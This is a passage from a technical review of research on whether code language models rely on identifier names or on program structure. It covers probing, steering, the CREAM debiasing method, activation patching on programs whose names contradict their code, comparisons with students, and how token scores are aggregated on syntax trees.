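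The first test paired each variable that had a given role with a similar variable that didn't. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random variable with the role above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes averaged 0.906 to 0.913, depending on the model.

Replacing the variable's name with a neutral placeholder had little effect on the probes. On a subset of 100 pairs per role, it lowered their AUROC by 0.006 to 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier that saw only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. But the renaming left other names and the comments in place, so the probes could still have used those.

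The harder test used 1,698 edits like those in the table, which remove a variable's role but keep its name. Language models had checked that each edit did this. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81.3% to 87.7% of pairs. A classifier that saw only the characters of the code up to the same point did so in 75.0%, so the surface text accounts for much, but not all, of the probes' success.

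The difference in the probes' accuracy between two positions supports the idea that they respond to the update itself. At the variable's original position, before the model has read the rest of the line, the probes ranked 50% to 59% of the pairs correctly in one of the layers tested. At the end of the statement, with no inserted `print`, they ranked 79% to 92% correctly.

Yet the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The two results are compatible. Suppose a probe labels a variable a gatherer when its score is above 0.5, and it gives `total` a score of 0.9 in the original and 0.7 after the edit. It has ranked the pair correctly but still labels the edited variable a gatherer. The activations evidently reflect the change, but the loop, the initial zero and a name like `total` may still suggest a gatherer.

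### Clusters of activations

A probe can only detect the properties a researcher trains it to detect. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) instead used an algorithm to group tokens with similar activations, then looked at what the tokens in each group had in common. In CodeBERT, one group contained names ending in 1, such as `sum1` and `ans1`, another contained access modifiers, such as `public` and `private`, and a third contained mathematical functions, such as `abs` and `floor`. Spelling remained important even in the last layer, where about a third of the 350 groups consisted of tokens with the same prefix.

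To see how stable the groups were, the researchers edited the code and measured how much each group overlapped with its earlier version. Their index is 0 if the groups stay the same and 1 if nothing overlaps. It averaged 0.288 across the edits, but was about 0.33 for renaming and up to 0.47 for reordering statements. If two groups are the same size, an index of 0.33 means they share about 80% of their tokens, and 0.47 means about 69%.

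Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups reflect meaning. Reordering keeps every name, so its larger effect suggests that activations depend on more than names. But if the groups reflected only what a program does, reordering that preserves behaviour shouldn't disturb them more than renaming does. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to edits that change behaviour, which ought to disturb the groups more than edits that preserve it.

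### Why decodable information may go unused

Activations probably also contain the length of a variable's name, and a probe could learn to read it. That would not show that the model uses the length of `total` to work out what the function returns. A probe learns whatever pattern in the activations separates the labelled examples, and the model's later layers may ignore that pattern. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to change it inside the model and check that the output changes accordingly.

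Vasson and colleagues attempted this on short Python problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few recurring features, and picked the features most closely associated with each role. Then they either removed a feature from the model or strengthened it while the model wrote code, which is called steering. Here are the results of removal, for cases where the model's normal solution contained the role:

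| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed its tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

Removing features often made the role disappear, but the resulting program usually failed its tests. The rates in the last column exceed the rate for randomly chosen features by only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. Strengthening features worked no better. When the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention to avoid losing correct programs, the best setting was zero for 10 of the 11 combinations of model and role.

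Steering had some successes. Gemma 3 4B had answered one problem with a bare `return 0`, but after steering with a most-wanted-holder feature, it wrote a working search for the most frequent item. The researchers chose that example to illustrate what steering can do, but all six cases they drew at random failed their tests.

The models may still use roles despite these results. Steering a single feature can be a poor way to control information that the model uses, for example if that information is spread over many features or if the feature also affects something else. The models were also weak at the task without steering. Gemma 3 4B solved only 14 of the 121 problems, so there were few correct programs to preserve.

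Results from asking models directly also hint that they can't use everything a probe can read. Given a definition of the role and eight worked examples, Gemma 3 27B correctly judged whether a variable had that role in 72.1% of cases, and Gemma 3 12B did so in about 66%. Guessing would give 50%. The probes averaged 83% on the pairs in the renaming test before renaming. The two tests used different variables, and the probes were trained on thousands of labels, so part of the gap may come from that training.

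### Judging whether two programs do the same thing

If a model follows data flow, it should recognise a program that takes a detour. Here is `count_even` with uninformative names and two detours:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    c = a
    d = 1 + 1
    for e in c:
        if e % d == 0:
            b += 1
    return b
```

A compiler can undo both edits, using copy propagation to replace `c` with `a` and constant folding to work out that `d` is always 2. In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025) made edits like these to 11 small Python programs. In January and February 2025, they asked seven chatbots whether the edited versions were equivalent to the originals. The chatbots wrongly rejected about 41% of the equivalent versions, and 29% when the prompt explained what kinds of edit to expect.

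The chatbots' accuracy depended strongly on the edit. They answered correctly for 76% of the versions with only constant folding, 69% with only copies and 49% with both. They had particular trouble with lists. In Python, `c = a` gives an existing list a second name rather than copying it, and most of the chatbots confused the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 79% correct through Anthropic's site, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, with 44%.

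This is the most direct evidence against models following program structure, but the other half of the experiment weakens it. Laneve and colleagues also included versions with a small bug, such as a changed index. With no explanation in the prompt, the chatbots accepted 54% of the equivalent versions but only 7% of the buggy ones. The buggy versions had the same detours and uninformative names, so a model that judged only by how the code looked overall should have accepted both at similar rates. The chatbots seem to have detected changes in behaviour, with a bias towards answering "not equivalent" in unclear cases.

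Newer models do much better. In June 2025, the general view was still the one in the title of *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which also pairs programs with subtly broken versions. By October 2026, *SCRBench* (2026) found that the stronger models scored close to perfect on 4,500 pairs, although weaker models did worse as the number of successive edits grew. It also notes that a correct yes-or-no answer doesn't show that a model has worked out what each edit does.

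A proof is harder to get right by luck. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) has models prove that two programs are equivalent, and software checks every step. During the study, the acceptance rate rose from 53.0% to 79.5% for GLM-5.3 and from 40.5% to 73.5% for GPT-6-Luna. Models also accepted 27 of 411 individual claims that an automatic solver had refuted. An accepted proof doesn't show how the model found it, but the checker would not accept a proof on the basis of similar-looking text alone.

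### Training on code without informative names

If ordinary training lets models rely on names, different training might make them rely more on structure. In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 55 million pairs of source files and obfuscated copies, in which labels such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0` replace up to 90% of the names. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to translate each version into the other, and also to predict ordinary code and text as usual. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on the same amount of text without obfuscation.

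The table shows results for the largest size. ReCode takes a standard set of Python problems and edits the prompts without changing what they ask for, and Multipl-E has problems in five languages with no such edits. The last column is for a model that had finished ordinary training and then received a smaller dose of obfuscated pairs:

| Test | Ordinary training | Obfuscated code from early on | Obfuscated code added afterwards |
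| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCode, formatting edits | 34.70 | 45.29 | 35.65 |
| ReCode, syntax edits | 26.20 | 35.97 | 26.86 |
| ReCode, function-name edits | 14.72 | 20.11 | 15.85 |
| Multipl-E | 16.70 | 23.55 | 17.92 |
| Finding defects (F1 score) | 64.36 | 65.42 | 63.94 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that training on obfuscated code improves a model's grasp of both syntax and meaning. The gains in writing code are large, but they don't show that the model depends less on names. The ReCode scores measure success on edited prompts, not how much the edits reduce success. In relative terms, they rose by 31% to 37%, while the score on the unedited Multipl-E problems rose by 41%. A model that had only improved at writing code in general would show much the same pattern. Defect detection, which should benefit from a better understanding of control flow and data flow, improved by only about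 one point.

Adding obfuscated pairs after ordinary training made little difference. Shen and colleagues had more success retraining CodeT5 with neutral names mixed in, but they trained and tested it on the same task. Paul and colleagues hoped a translation exercise would bring a general improvement.

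## What a changed answer shows about the model

Both sides of this disagreement rely on results in which a researcher renames the identifiers in a program and the model does worse. The drop has at least three possible explanations. The old names may have contained useful information that the new ones lack. The new names may look so unlike the training data that the model handles the whole program badly. Or a new name may be wrong, and the model may have relied on it instead of the code. Only this last explanation, called override below, means that the model ignored what the program does.

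### Telling the explanations apart

No single comparison separates all three, but several narrow them down:

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original and neutral names | the effect of removing information without adding a false hint | whether the placeholders are simply unfamiliar |
| Neutral names and rare but natural ones | the effect of unfamiliar text | whether the natural words bring in associations of their own |
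| Neutral and misleading names | the effect of a false hint | whether the model followed the hint or the contradiction confused it |
| Wrong answers and the false name's meaning | override | whether the model misread the code or took the name as the programmer's intention |

Write A for a model's accuracy. The loss from misleading names then splits into two parts:

A(original) − A(misleading) = [A(original) − A(neutral)] + [A(neutral) − A(misleading)]

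Neutral and misleading names both remove the information in the original names, so losing that information can affect only the drop from original to neutral names. In the donor-name test from *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, GPT-3.5 scored 92.84% with the original names, 81.35% with neutral names and 52.39% with the donor's names. That drop was therefore about 11 points, and the further drop with the donor's names was about 29. The three stronger models scored almost the same with neutral names as with the originals.

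To check for override directly, a researcher needs an input for which the function's name and code imply different answers. If `count_even` is renamed `count_odd`, the right answer for `[3, 4, 8]` is still 2, but a model that follows the name would answer 1. An answer of 0 or 3 would suggest confusion. The input `[3, 4]` would be useless, because the answer is 1 under both the name and the code.

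Lost information and unfamiliar text are harder to separate. The best available data come from *When Names Disappear*, which tested output prediction with several kinds of new name. Here are the percentages of correct outputs, averaged over its four models:

| Names | Contest problems (LiveCodeBench) | Python classes (ClassEval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Misleading | 87.2 | 81.1 |
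| Neutral | 83.5 | 81.4 |
| From another field | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Lookalike strings | 76.3 | 75.8 |

All four kinds of renaming discard the original names, yet on the contest problems the last four rows differ by up to 11 points, so lost information does not explain the whole effect. Misleading names lower the score by only 3.2 points there, so the lost information probably accounts for no more than that. Neutral names lower it by 6.9 points, and the extra loss presumably comes from the placeholders themselves. The 3.2-point estimate would be too low if the misleading names kept some of the information, for example by misdescribing what a function does but still correctly indicating that a variable is a list.

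Names from another field, such as `adrenaline_fd`, should show what happens when the text is natural but uninformative. Results with these names were worse than with neutral names on the contest problems but better on the classes, so they don't settle how much unfamiliarity matters. The names are also unusual in context, since programs rarely use terms from an unrelated field.

Even a clean measurement of the information a model loses when names are removed would not show whether the names had provided evidence about the program or prompted a memorised answer. In the same paper's memory test, familiar names sometimes led a model to repeat a published output after the input had changed.

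### Subtracting the effect of names

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the good and bad effects of names inside the model's calculation. In their main example, a model correctly names a sorting function `sort`. When the array is renamed from `arr` to `f`, the model answers `open` instead, possibly because Java functions that open files often call the file `f`.

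Their method, CREAM, starts from a causal graph with three routes to the prediction:

```
code without names ───────────────────────→ prediction
code and names ───→ combined knowledge ───→ prediction
names alone ──────────────────────────────→ prediction
```

Gao and colleagues treat the first two routes as helpful and the direct route from names as misleading. In the example, the letter `f` suggests `open` by the direct route, whatever the loops around it do. CREAM estimates how strong this suggestion is and subtracts it:

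1. Split each program into the code without its names, the names alone, and the whole program.
2. Train one network to score the possible answers for each of these inputs. Call the scores *Z*_code, *Z*_names and *Z*_whole.
3. For a new program, estimate the total effect from all three scores, then subtract the direct effect of the names, multiplied by a weight α between 0 and 1.

After the constants drop out, the final score for each answer is

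*Z* = *Z*_code + *Z*_whole + (1 − α) *Z*_names

Here is an example with invented scores for the sorting function:

| Answer | *Z*_code | *Z*_whole | *Z*_names | Total with α = 0 | Total with α = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `sort` | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| `open` | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Without the subtraction `open` wins, and with it `sort` does.

The researchers tested CREAM on code in which they had replaced each identifier with a random one from the same dataset. These are the results for CodeBERT, with F1 scores for function naming (averaged over six languages) and accuracy for the other tasks:

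| Task | Original names | Original, with CREAM | Random names | Random, with CREAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function naming | 40.81 | 40.49 | 17.91 | 26.08 |
| Defect detection | 63.47 | 64.05 | 57.24 | 62.01 |
| Sorting programs by purpose | 97.96 | 98.28 | 95.76 | 97.56 |

CREAM clearly makes the model more robust while barely reducing its performance on ordinary code. It is less clear that the subtraction causes this improvement. When Gao and colleagues removed the subtraction by setting α to 0, the score on randomly named PHP functions was 31.26, compared with 23.43 for plain CodeBERT and 35.80 for full CREAM. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore came from training on the three inputs and adding up their scores. For defect detection, the share was about 85%. They acknowledge that CREAM resembles an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, but they did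 not compare it with ordinary ensembles.

The causal graph also assumes the distinction it is supposed to measure. The whole-program score can still depend on a false name, and CREAM never subtracts that part. The direct effect is also not purely harmful, since performance on original code peaked at an α of about 0.6 and fell as more of the effect was removed. On randomly named code, performance kept rising up to an α of 1, as expected when the names are worthless.

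Another problem with using CREAM to explain an existing model is that it trains a new one, as does fine-tuning on text with gaps. The size of *Z*_names shows how well CREAM's network can perform using names alone, but the original CodeBERT may have used names differently.

### Programs whose names and code disagree

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, left their models as they were and intervened while the models ran. They wrote 45 short Python programs in three versions each. A version of `count_even` would look like this:

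| Version | Name | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | `count_even` | `n % 2 == 0` |
| Changed cue | `count_odd` | `n % 2 == 0` |
| Changed code | `count_even` | `n % 2 == 1` |

A cue is text that suggests what a program does without affecting its behaviour, such as a function name or a comment. A fair test needs edits that preserve the program's behaviour and edits that change it. The study makes the first kind by changing the cue and the second by changing the code. Each edit changes only one or two places. It also keeps the number of subtokens the same for every model, which matters for the intervention. Unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain any drop, since `odd` is as ordinary a word as `even`.

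Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024, had to predict each program's output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Aligned | Changed cue | Changed code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

The average drop was 39.7 percentage points, and all eight drops were statistically significant. Up to 49% of a model's answers to the conflicting programs matched the misleading cue, and such answers often outnumbered the correct ones.

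These figures are not error rates for ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of versions only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and then gave the cue's answer to the conflicting one. At least one in four answers to the conflicting versions therefore had to be an error of this kind, so the selection alone could produce a drop of 25 points.

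Matching the cue is also weaker evidence for some programs than for others. In one example, the correct output is `True` and the cue suggests `False`, so a model that guessed wrongly would seem to have followed the cue even if it had ignored it.

None of the three versions has neutral names, so the experiment can't show how many of the correct answers to aligned programs came from the cue. The results for changed code suggest that some did. A model that had worked out the aligned answers from the code should have been able to do the same after `== 0` became `== 1`, unless the name misled it.

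### Replacing one activation at a time

The variable-role probes could show only that activations contain some information. Activation patching tests whether changing an activation also changes the answer. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model keeps for each subtoken and that every layer reads and adds to. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the aligned program and save the residual stream for every subtoken at every layer.
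2. Do the same for the conflicting program.
3. Run the conflicting program again. At one layer and one position, overwrite the numbers with those saved from the aligned program, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the model's preference has moved towards the answer for the aligned program.
5. Repeat this for each layer and each position from the first changed word onwards. Then swap the roles of the two programs.

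The versions need equal numbers of subtokens because step 3 copies numbers between matching positions.

To measure the shift, let *m* be the model's raw score for the source program's answer minus its score for the other answer. The source is the program that supplies the saved numbers, and the destination is the one that receives them:

recovery = (*m*_patched − *m*_destination) / (*m*_source − *m*_destination)

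Suppose the model scores the answer 2 higher than the answer 1 by 3 points for the aligned `count_even`, but lower by 2 points when the function is named `count_odd`. With the aligned program as the source, *m*_source is 3 and *m*_destination is −2. If a patch brings *m* to 0.5, the recovery is 2.5/5, or 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch left *m* unchanged, and 1 means it moved *m* all the way to the source value.

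Across 720 combinations of model, program, edit and direction, the strongest effects appeared at three kinds of position:

| Position | Layer with the strongest effect (median) | Recovery (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last position, where the model produces its answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32. A carrier token is a token between the edit and the answer where a patch reaches a recovery of at least 0.3. A typical run had only one carrier token, although the average was 3.67. In one example, where `odd` replaced `even` in the cue, the carrier token was the `0` in the program's test for even numbers.

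Any model of this type would produce something close to the top and bottom rows of the table, because overwriting the changed word in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the word back, and the numbers at the last position in a late layer are more or less the answer. The carriers are the main finding. In the example, the model's internal version of the `0` depends on whether the earlier text mentioned odd or even numbers, so the cue evidently affects how the model processes the condition, well before it chooses an answer.

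That is consistent with the model overriding the code, but it doesn't show why a model does so in one program and not in another. Abdelsalam and colleagues included runs in which the model had answered correctly, since patching needs only two versions and two candidate answers. The layer pattern shows where the difference between the versions travels. To explain why the model overrides the code, a study would have to compare runs in which the model followed the cue with runs in which it followed the code. Patching the residual stream also can't identify which parts of the network move the information.

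### When following the name may be right

In a second task, the same models wrote three unit tests for each program. The share of tests that matched the program's behavior also fell, by 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points after a changed cue and by 30.3 to 43.9 after changed code. Depending on the model and the edit, 18% to 42% of the tests expected the result that the cue suggested. Up to 15% used an input like `[3, 4]`, for which the cue and the code imply the same result, so the test passes without revealing the conflict.

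Patching gave similar results for these tests. Some carriers were in the program, around layers 8 to 10, and others were in the part of the test that the model had already written, around layers 11 to 13.

It is debatable whether a test that follows the function's name instead of its code is a mistake. Someone who writes `count_even` and then types `== 1` has probably made a slip, and a test based on the name would catch it. Abdelsalam and colleagues say that neither the name nor the code is authoritative without outside information, although they score answers by what the program does. Following the name is clearly an error when the question is what the code returns, but it can be reasonable when the question is what the code should do.

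### How people cope with the same edits

Defenders of code models reply that programmers also rely on names. Shen and colleagues accept this and cite earlier research in which descriptive names helped people find bugs faster, while misleading names gave them a false first impression. They think neither people nor models should ignore names, and that what matters is how a reader responds when a name conflicts with other evidence.

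*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports the student experiment that *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* later repeated with small models. Each of the 50 students had 75 minutes to predict the outputs of 12 short functions with pencil and paper. Overall, neutral and misleading names each lowered the students' accuracy by only about two percentage points.

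The students' averages conceal opposite results in the two languages. The table sets them beside the only two models that did reasonably well, with all figures in percent:

| Language and reader | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript, students | 43 | 21 | 26 |
| JavaScript, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58 | 58 | 38 |
| JavaScript, SmolLM3-3B | 40 | 45 | 26 |
| Python, students | 38 | 53 | 50 |
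| Python, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Python, SmolLM3-3B | 50 | 43 | 42 |

In JavaScript, misleading names lowered the students' and the models' scores by similar amounts, but apparently for different reasons. The students did at least as badly with neutral names, so they must have relied on the old names or struggled with the new ones, which were short and hard to tell apart. Neutral names did not lower the models' scores, but misleading ones lowered them by about 20 points, as override predicts. In Python, the students did better after either kind of renaming. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names had tempted them to guess. Chance may also explain part of the improvement, because each of the students' figures is based on 47 to 67 answers about the same ten functions.

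The original versions also lacked their real function names. Nguyen and colleagues replaced every function's name with a placeholder such as `myFunct`, or with a false name in the misleading versions. The students' small overall drop is therefore weak evidence of how much programmers normally depend on function names, which had the largest effect in Face/Off.

Students took 140 seconds on average with the original names and about a minute longer after the edits. In most conditions, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, presumably because the better programmers were quicker, but with misleading names the correct answers were slower. This suggests that the students who succeeded distrusted the names and traced the code, although the study didn't record how they worked. Similarly, the strongest models' accuracy collapsed when the prompt allowed only a short response, and the odds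 of a correct answer were about 12 times higher without that limit.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also compared which questions students and models found hard. The correlation with the students' accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 for the four models trained to reason before answering, and was 0.10 or less for the other three. Each version of a function had only about six student answers, so even a model that behaved exactly like a student would have a correlation well below 1. But a model can find the same questions hard as students do without reading code the same way. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, although its accuracy, averaged over all the prompts and both languages, was only 3% to 6%, depending on the version of the code.

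The most experienced students differed from every model. Their accuracy rose from 40.5% with the original names to 44.0% with neutral names and 55.6% with misleading ones, while the less experienced groups' accuracy fell. This result may not hold up, since 55.6% works out at only 15 of 27 answers. The top category in the original survey was also only "more than a year" of experience.

On a separate set of 50 problems, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen measured the models' confidence in their wrong answers by the average log-probability of the response. Compared with neutral names, misleading names raised this confidence for 24 problems and lowered it for 26. One might expect more consistent confidence if the misleading names simply overrode the code, so some of the errors may come from confusion instead.

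Programmers rely on names too, which is a good answer to anyone who treats all use of names as a defect. It is less convincing as a defence of override, because the students show that people can resist false names at least some of the time, and the slower ones apparently did so by reading the code. The students are a modest standard, though, since they got most of the questions wrong even with the original variable names. They also couldn't run the program, which is the most obvious way to check a doubtful name.

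## How token scores are added up on the syntax tree

Renaming a variable or patching an activation tests one small part of a prediction at a time. To describe a whole function, researchers usually score every subtoken and then combine the scores on the syntax tree, so that a programmer can read one number for a condition, a loop or a parameter list. They first determine which subtokens belong to which node (alignment), then combine those subtokens' scores into one score for the node (aggregation). Choices in either step can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

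### Matching subtokens to nodes

A parser records where each node starts and ends in the text, and a tokenizer can do the same for subtokens. Take the first line of `count_even`, `def count_even(nums):`, cut into the same five pieces as before. Positions count from 0, and each end is the first position after the piece:

| Subtoken | Position | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `def` | 0–3 | the keyword |
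| ` count` | 3–9 | a space and the start of the function's name (4–14) |
| `_even` | 9–14 | the rest of the name |
| `(nums` | 14–19 | the opening bracket (14–15) and the parameter `nums` (15–19) |
| `):` | 19–21 | the closing bracket (19–20), which ends the parameter list, and the colon (20–21), which lies outside it |

*Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) presents ASTxplainer, which assigns each node all the subtokens within its range. Applied strictly, this rule assigns only `_even` to the function's name, because ` count` starts one character before the name. The parameter `nums` gets no subtokens, and `):` is assigned to neither the bracket nor the colon.

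Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) describe a later version, ASTrust, in *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations*. It solves the first problem by ignoring spaces attached to a subtoken. They also state that several subtokens can share one leaf of the tree, but that one subtoken never belongs to several leaves. This is true of their example, a signature in which every bracket and comma is a separate subtoken, but `(nums` and `):` each belong to more than one leaf.

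TokenScope, Esmaeili's tool for colouring generated code by confidence, assigns each subtoken to a single syntax-tree entity. An entity is a candidate if it contains the subtoken or if the subtoken crosses the entity's start or end. The candidate with the highest priority gets the whole subtoken. Identifiers rank above punctuation, so all of `(nums` counts towards `nums` and none of it towards the bracket.

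That is sensible for a display, but it assumes that names matter more than brackets. If a researcher then compares the total influence of names and punctuation, some of the punctuation's share will already be counted under names. Esmaeili does not report how often subtokens cross boundaries, so it is hard to tell how large this effect is. One alternative is to split the score in proportion to character length, which would give the bracket a fifth of the score of `(nums`. Another is to attach the score to the smallest node that contains the whole subtoken. For `(nums` that node is the parameter list, but for `):` it is the entire function definition, which is correct but uninformative.

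After alignment, TokenScope can combine scores at the token, expression, statement, line and block levels. It currently handles only Python, and its parser may fail on unfinished code, which is a drawback for a tool that follows a program as the model writes it.

### Confidence is not influence

ASTxplainer and ASTrust both combine confidence scores, which don't show what influenced the model. After `def count_even(nums`, almost any code model will give `):` a high probability, but that probability doesn't show whether the model used the function's name or only the open bracket.

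Palacio and colleagues ran ASTxplainer with 12 models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on Python code newer than the models' training data. The weakest model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, had a median confidence of 0.74 for loops but only 0.32 for a category of identifiers, strings and comments. For the strongest, a 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model trained further on Python, the figures were 0.81 and 0.73. Palacio and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English do well on loops because `for` and `while` are also English words. Results like these can help a programmer decide which parts of generated code to check, but they don't explain why the model wrote any particular part.

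Palacio and colleagues also report that confidence in identifiers has a causal effect on a model's cross-entropy, estimated at −1.78 for the weakest model and −2.89 for the strongest. The ASTrust paper uses a similar analysis to validate its explanations. But cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability) over the same tokens, so if a model becomes more confident in identifiers and nothing else changes, its cross-entropy must fall. Because the relationship follows from this definition, it isn't evidence that the scores are good explanations.

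TokenScope keeps confidence separate from a second score, attention mass, which measures how much attention a token receives from the tokens after it. For token *i* in an output of *N* tokens, the formula is

attention mass(*i*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ *A*(*j*, *i*), summed over all *j* > *i*

where *A*(*j*, *i*) is the attention weight from token *j* to token *i*. This is closer to a saliency score, but it favours early tokens. The formula divides by *N* − 1 everywhere, although later tokens have fewer successors. Suppose an output has 101 tokens, and each token gives every earlier one a weight of 0.01. The first token then has an attention mass of 0.01, and the 51st has only 0.005. When TokenScope combines these values by node, a function's signature has an advantage over its `return` statement.

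A paper's wording can also confuse the two kinds of score. *PROTOCODE* (Bodla and Yang, 2025) puts example programs in a model's prompt and uses gradients to estimate how strongly the examples influenced each token of the new code. It then passes these scores up the syntax tree, as ASTrust does, but calls the result a confidence map. A reader could easily mistake a loop that depends heavily on the examples for one that the model was sure about.

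It is unclear whether a tree helps readers more than a plain list of tokens. In the ASTxplainer survey, 57% of the people who saw a row of tokens with their probabilities found it useful, compared with 43% for a tree showing only the constructs and 50% for a complete tree. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had only six or seven people, so the differences could easily be chance.

### Four values for one node

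Both Palacio papers illustrate aggregation with the parameter list of a function called `countCharts`. The node, `parameters`, has five children:

| Child | `(` | `string` | `,` | `character` | `)` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value for the whole node depends on the rule:

| Rule | Value | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.234 | nodes with a few very high values |
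| Median | 0.1 | nodes whose typical child scores high, whatever the exceptions |
| Maximum | 0.5 | nodes with many children, since one high value is enough |
| Sum | 1.17 | large nodes |

Both papers say they use the median, but the value they give for this node, 0.23, is the mean. The median would be less than half that.

The choice matters more when one token in a node has low confidence. Suppose an `if` statement has ten tokens with a confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.05. The median is 0.95 and the mean is 0.87, so both make the statement look safe. The minimum, 0.05, would be more useful to a programmer looking for mistakes.

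A mean also depends on which units it averages. The tokenizer split `string` and `character` into two subtokens each, and averaging all seven subtokens gives 0.239 instead of 0.234. This difference is tiny, but if every node averages its children's scores, a single colon can count as much as a whole loop body.

Palacio and colleagues point out that ASTrust relies on calibration, which means that tokens with a probability of 0.7 should be right about 70% of the time. Even with perfect calibration, 0.234 would not be the probability that the parameter list is right. The probability that the model writes exactly this list at this point is the product of the seven subtoken probabilities, about 6 in a million. That number has a clear meaning but is hard to use because it shrinks with every extra token.

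Summing is often the natural way to combine saliency scores. Shapley values, for instance, add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full input and an empty one, so a sum gives each node its share of that difference. However, positive and negative scores cancel out. If `n % 2` scores +0.6 and `== 0` scores −0.6, the condition `n % 2 == 0` gets a total of zero, the same as code that has no effect on the model's output.

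Adding absolute values gives 1.2 instead, but hides whether the condition supported or opposed the output. It also makes large nodes look important because of noise alone. If 100 subtokens have random scores that average zero, their sum will usually be around 10 times the size of a single score, while their absolute values will add up to nearly 100 times the size of a single score. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately avoids the cancellation and keeps the direction.

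In *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) averaged saliency scores by node type to compare programs with different names. Averaging also keeps a common node type from scoring high just for being common. They computed the scores with integrated gradients, which takes the difference between a model's output for a program and its output for an all-zero input and divides that difference among the program's tokens. On student programs that reverse the digits of a number, control statements and expressions both scored high for the two most accurate of the six tree-based models.

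### When a name comes in pieces

Another problem with summing Shapley values involves the tokenizer. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three subtokens are all present and 0 otherwise. Two of them, *a* and *b*, are the halves of a name such as `count_even`, and the third, *c*, is elsewhere in the program.

The last subtoken to arrive always gets the full credit of 1, because nothing changes before then. Each subtoken comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and *a* and *b* together have 2/3. If the whole name is treated as a single player, the only players are the name and *c*, and each gets 1/2.

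The name is twice as important as *c* by the first calculation and equally important by the second. If a tokenizer cuts the name into *k* pieces that are all necessary, their values add up to *k*/(*k* + 1), so a name looks more important the more pieces the tokenizer cuts it into.

Summing can also make a name look less important. Suppose the output needs *c* but only one of the two halves, because either half is enough to suggest the name:

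| What the output needs | Sum of *a* and *b* | Name as one player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| *c* and at least one of *a* and *b* | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two calculations agree if the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each group and the groups are statistically independent. Source code will rarely meet either condition, because a loop's contribution depends on the statements inside it, and a variable in one statement usually appears in others too.

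Jullum and colleagues recommend treating each group as one player, partly because this takes much less computation. Putting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the computation by a factor of more than ten trillion. Dividing `count_even` into its signature, assignment, loop and `return` statement leaves 16 subsets to test instead of 67 million. Vitale and colleagues' method, FeatureSHAP, also scores larger units like these directly.

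*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) also treats a group as one "super-feature" and always replaces its members together. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives each set of interacting inputs one joint value. In the example, *a*, *b* and *c* would form one set with a value of 1, which reflects the interaction but does not separate the name from *c*. *SyntaxShap*, a method for ordinary text, keeps individual tokens as players and only tests combinations that fit the sentence's parse tree.

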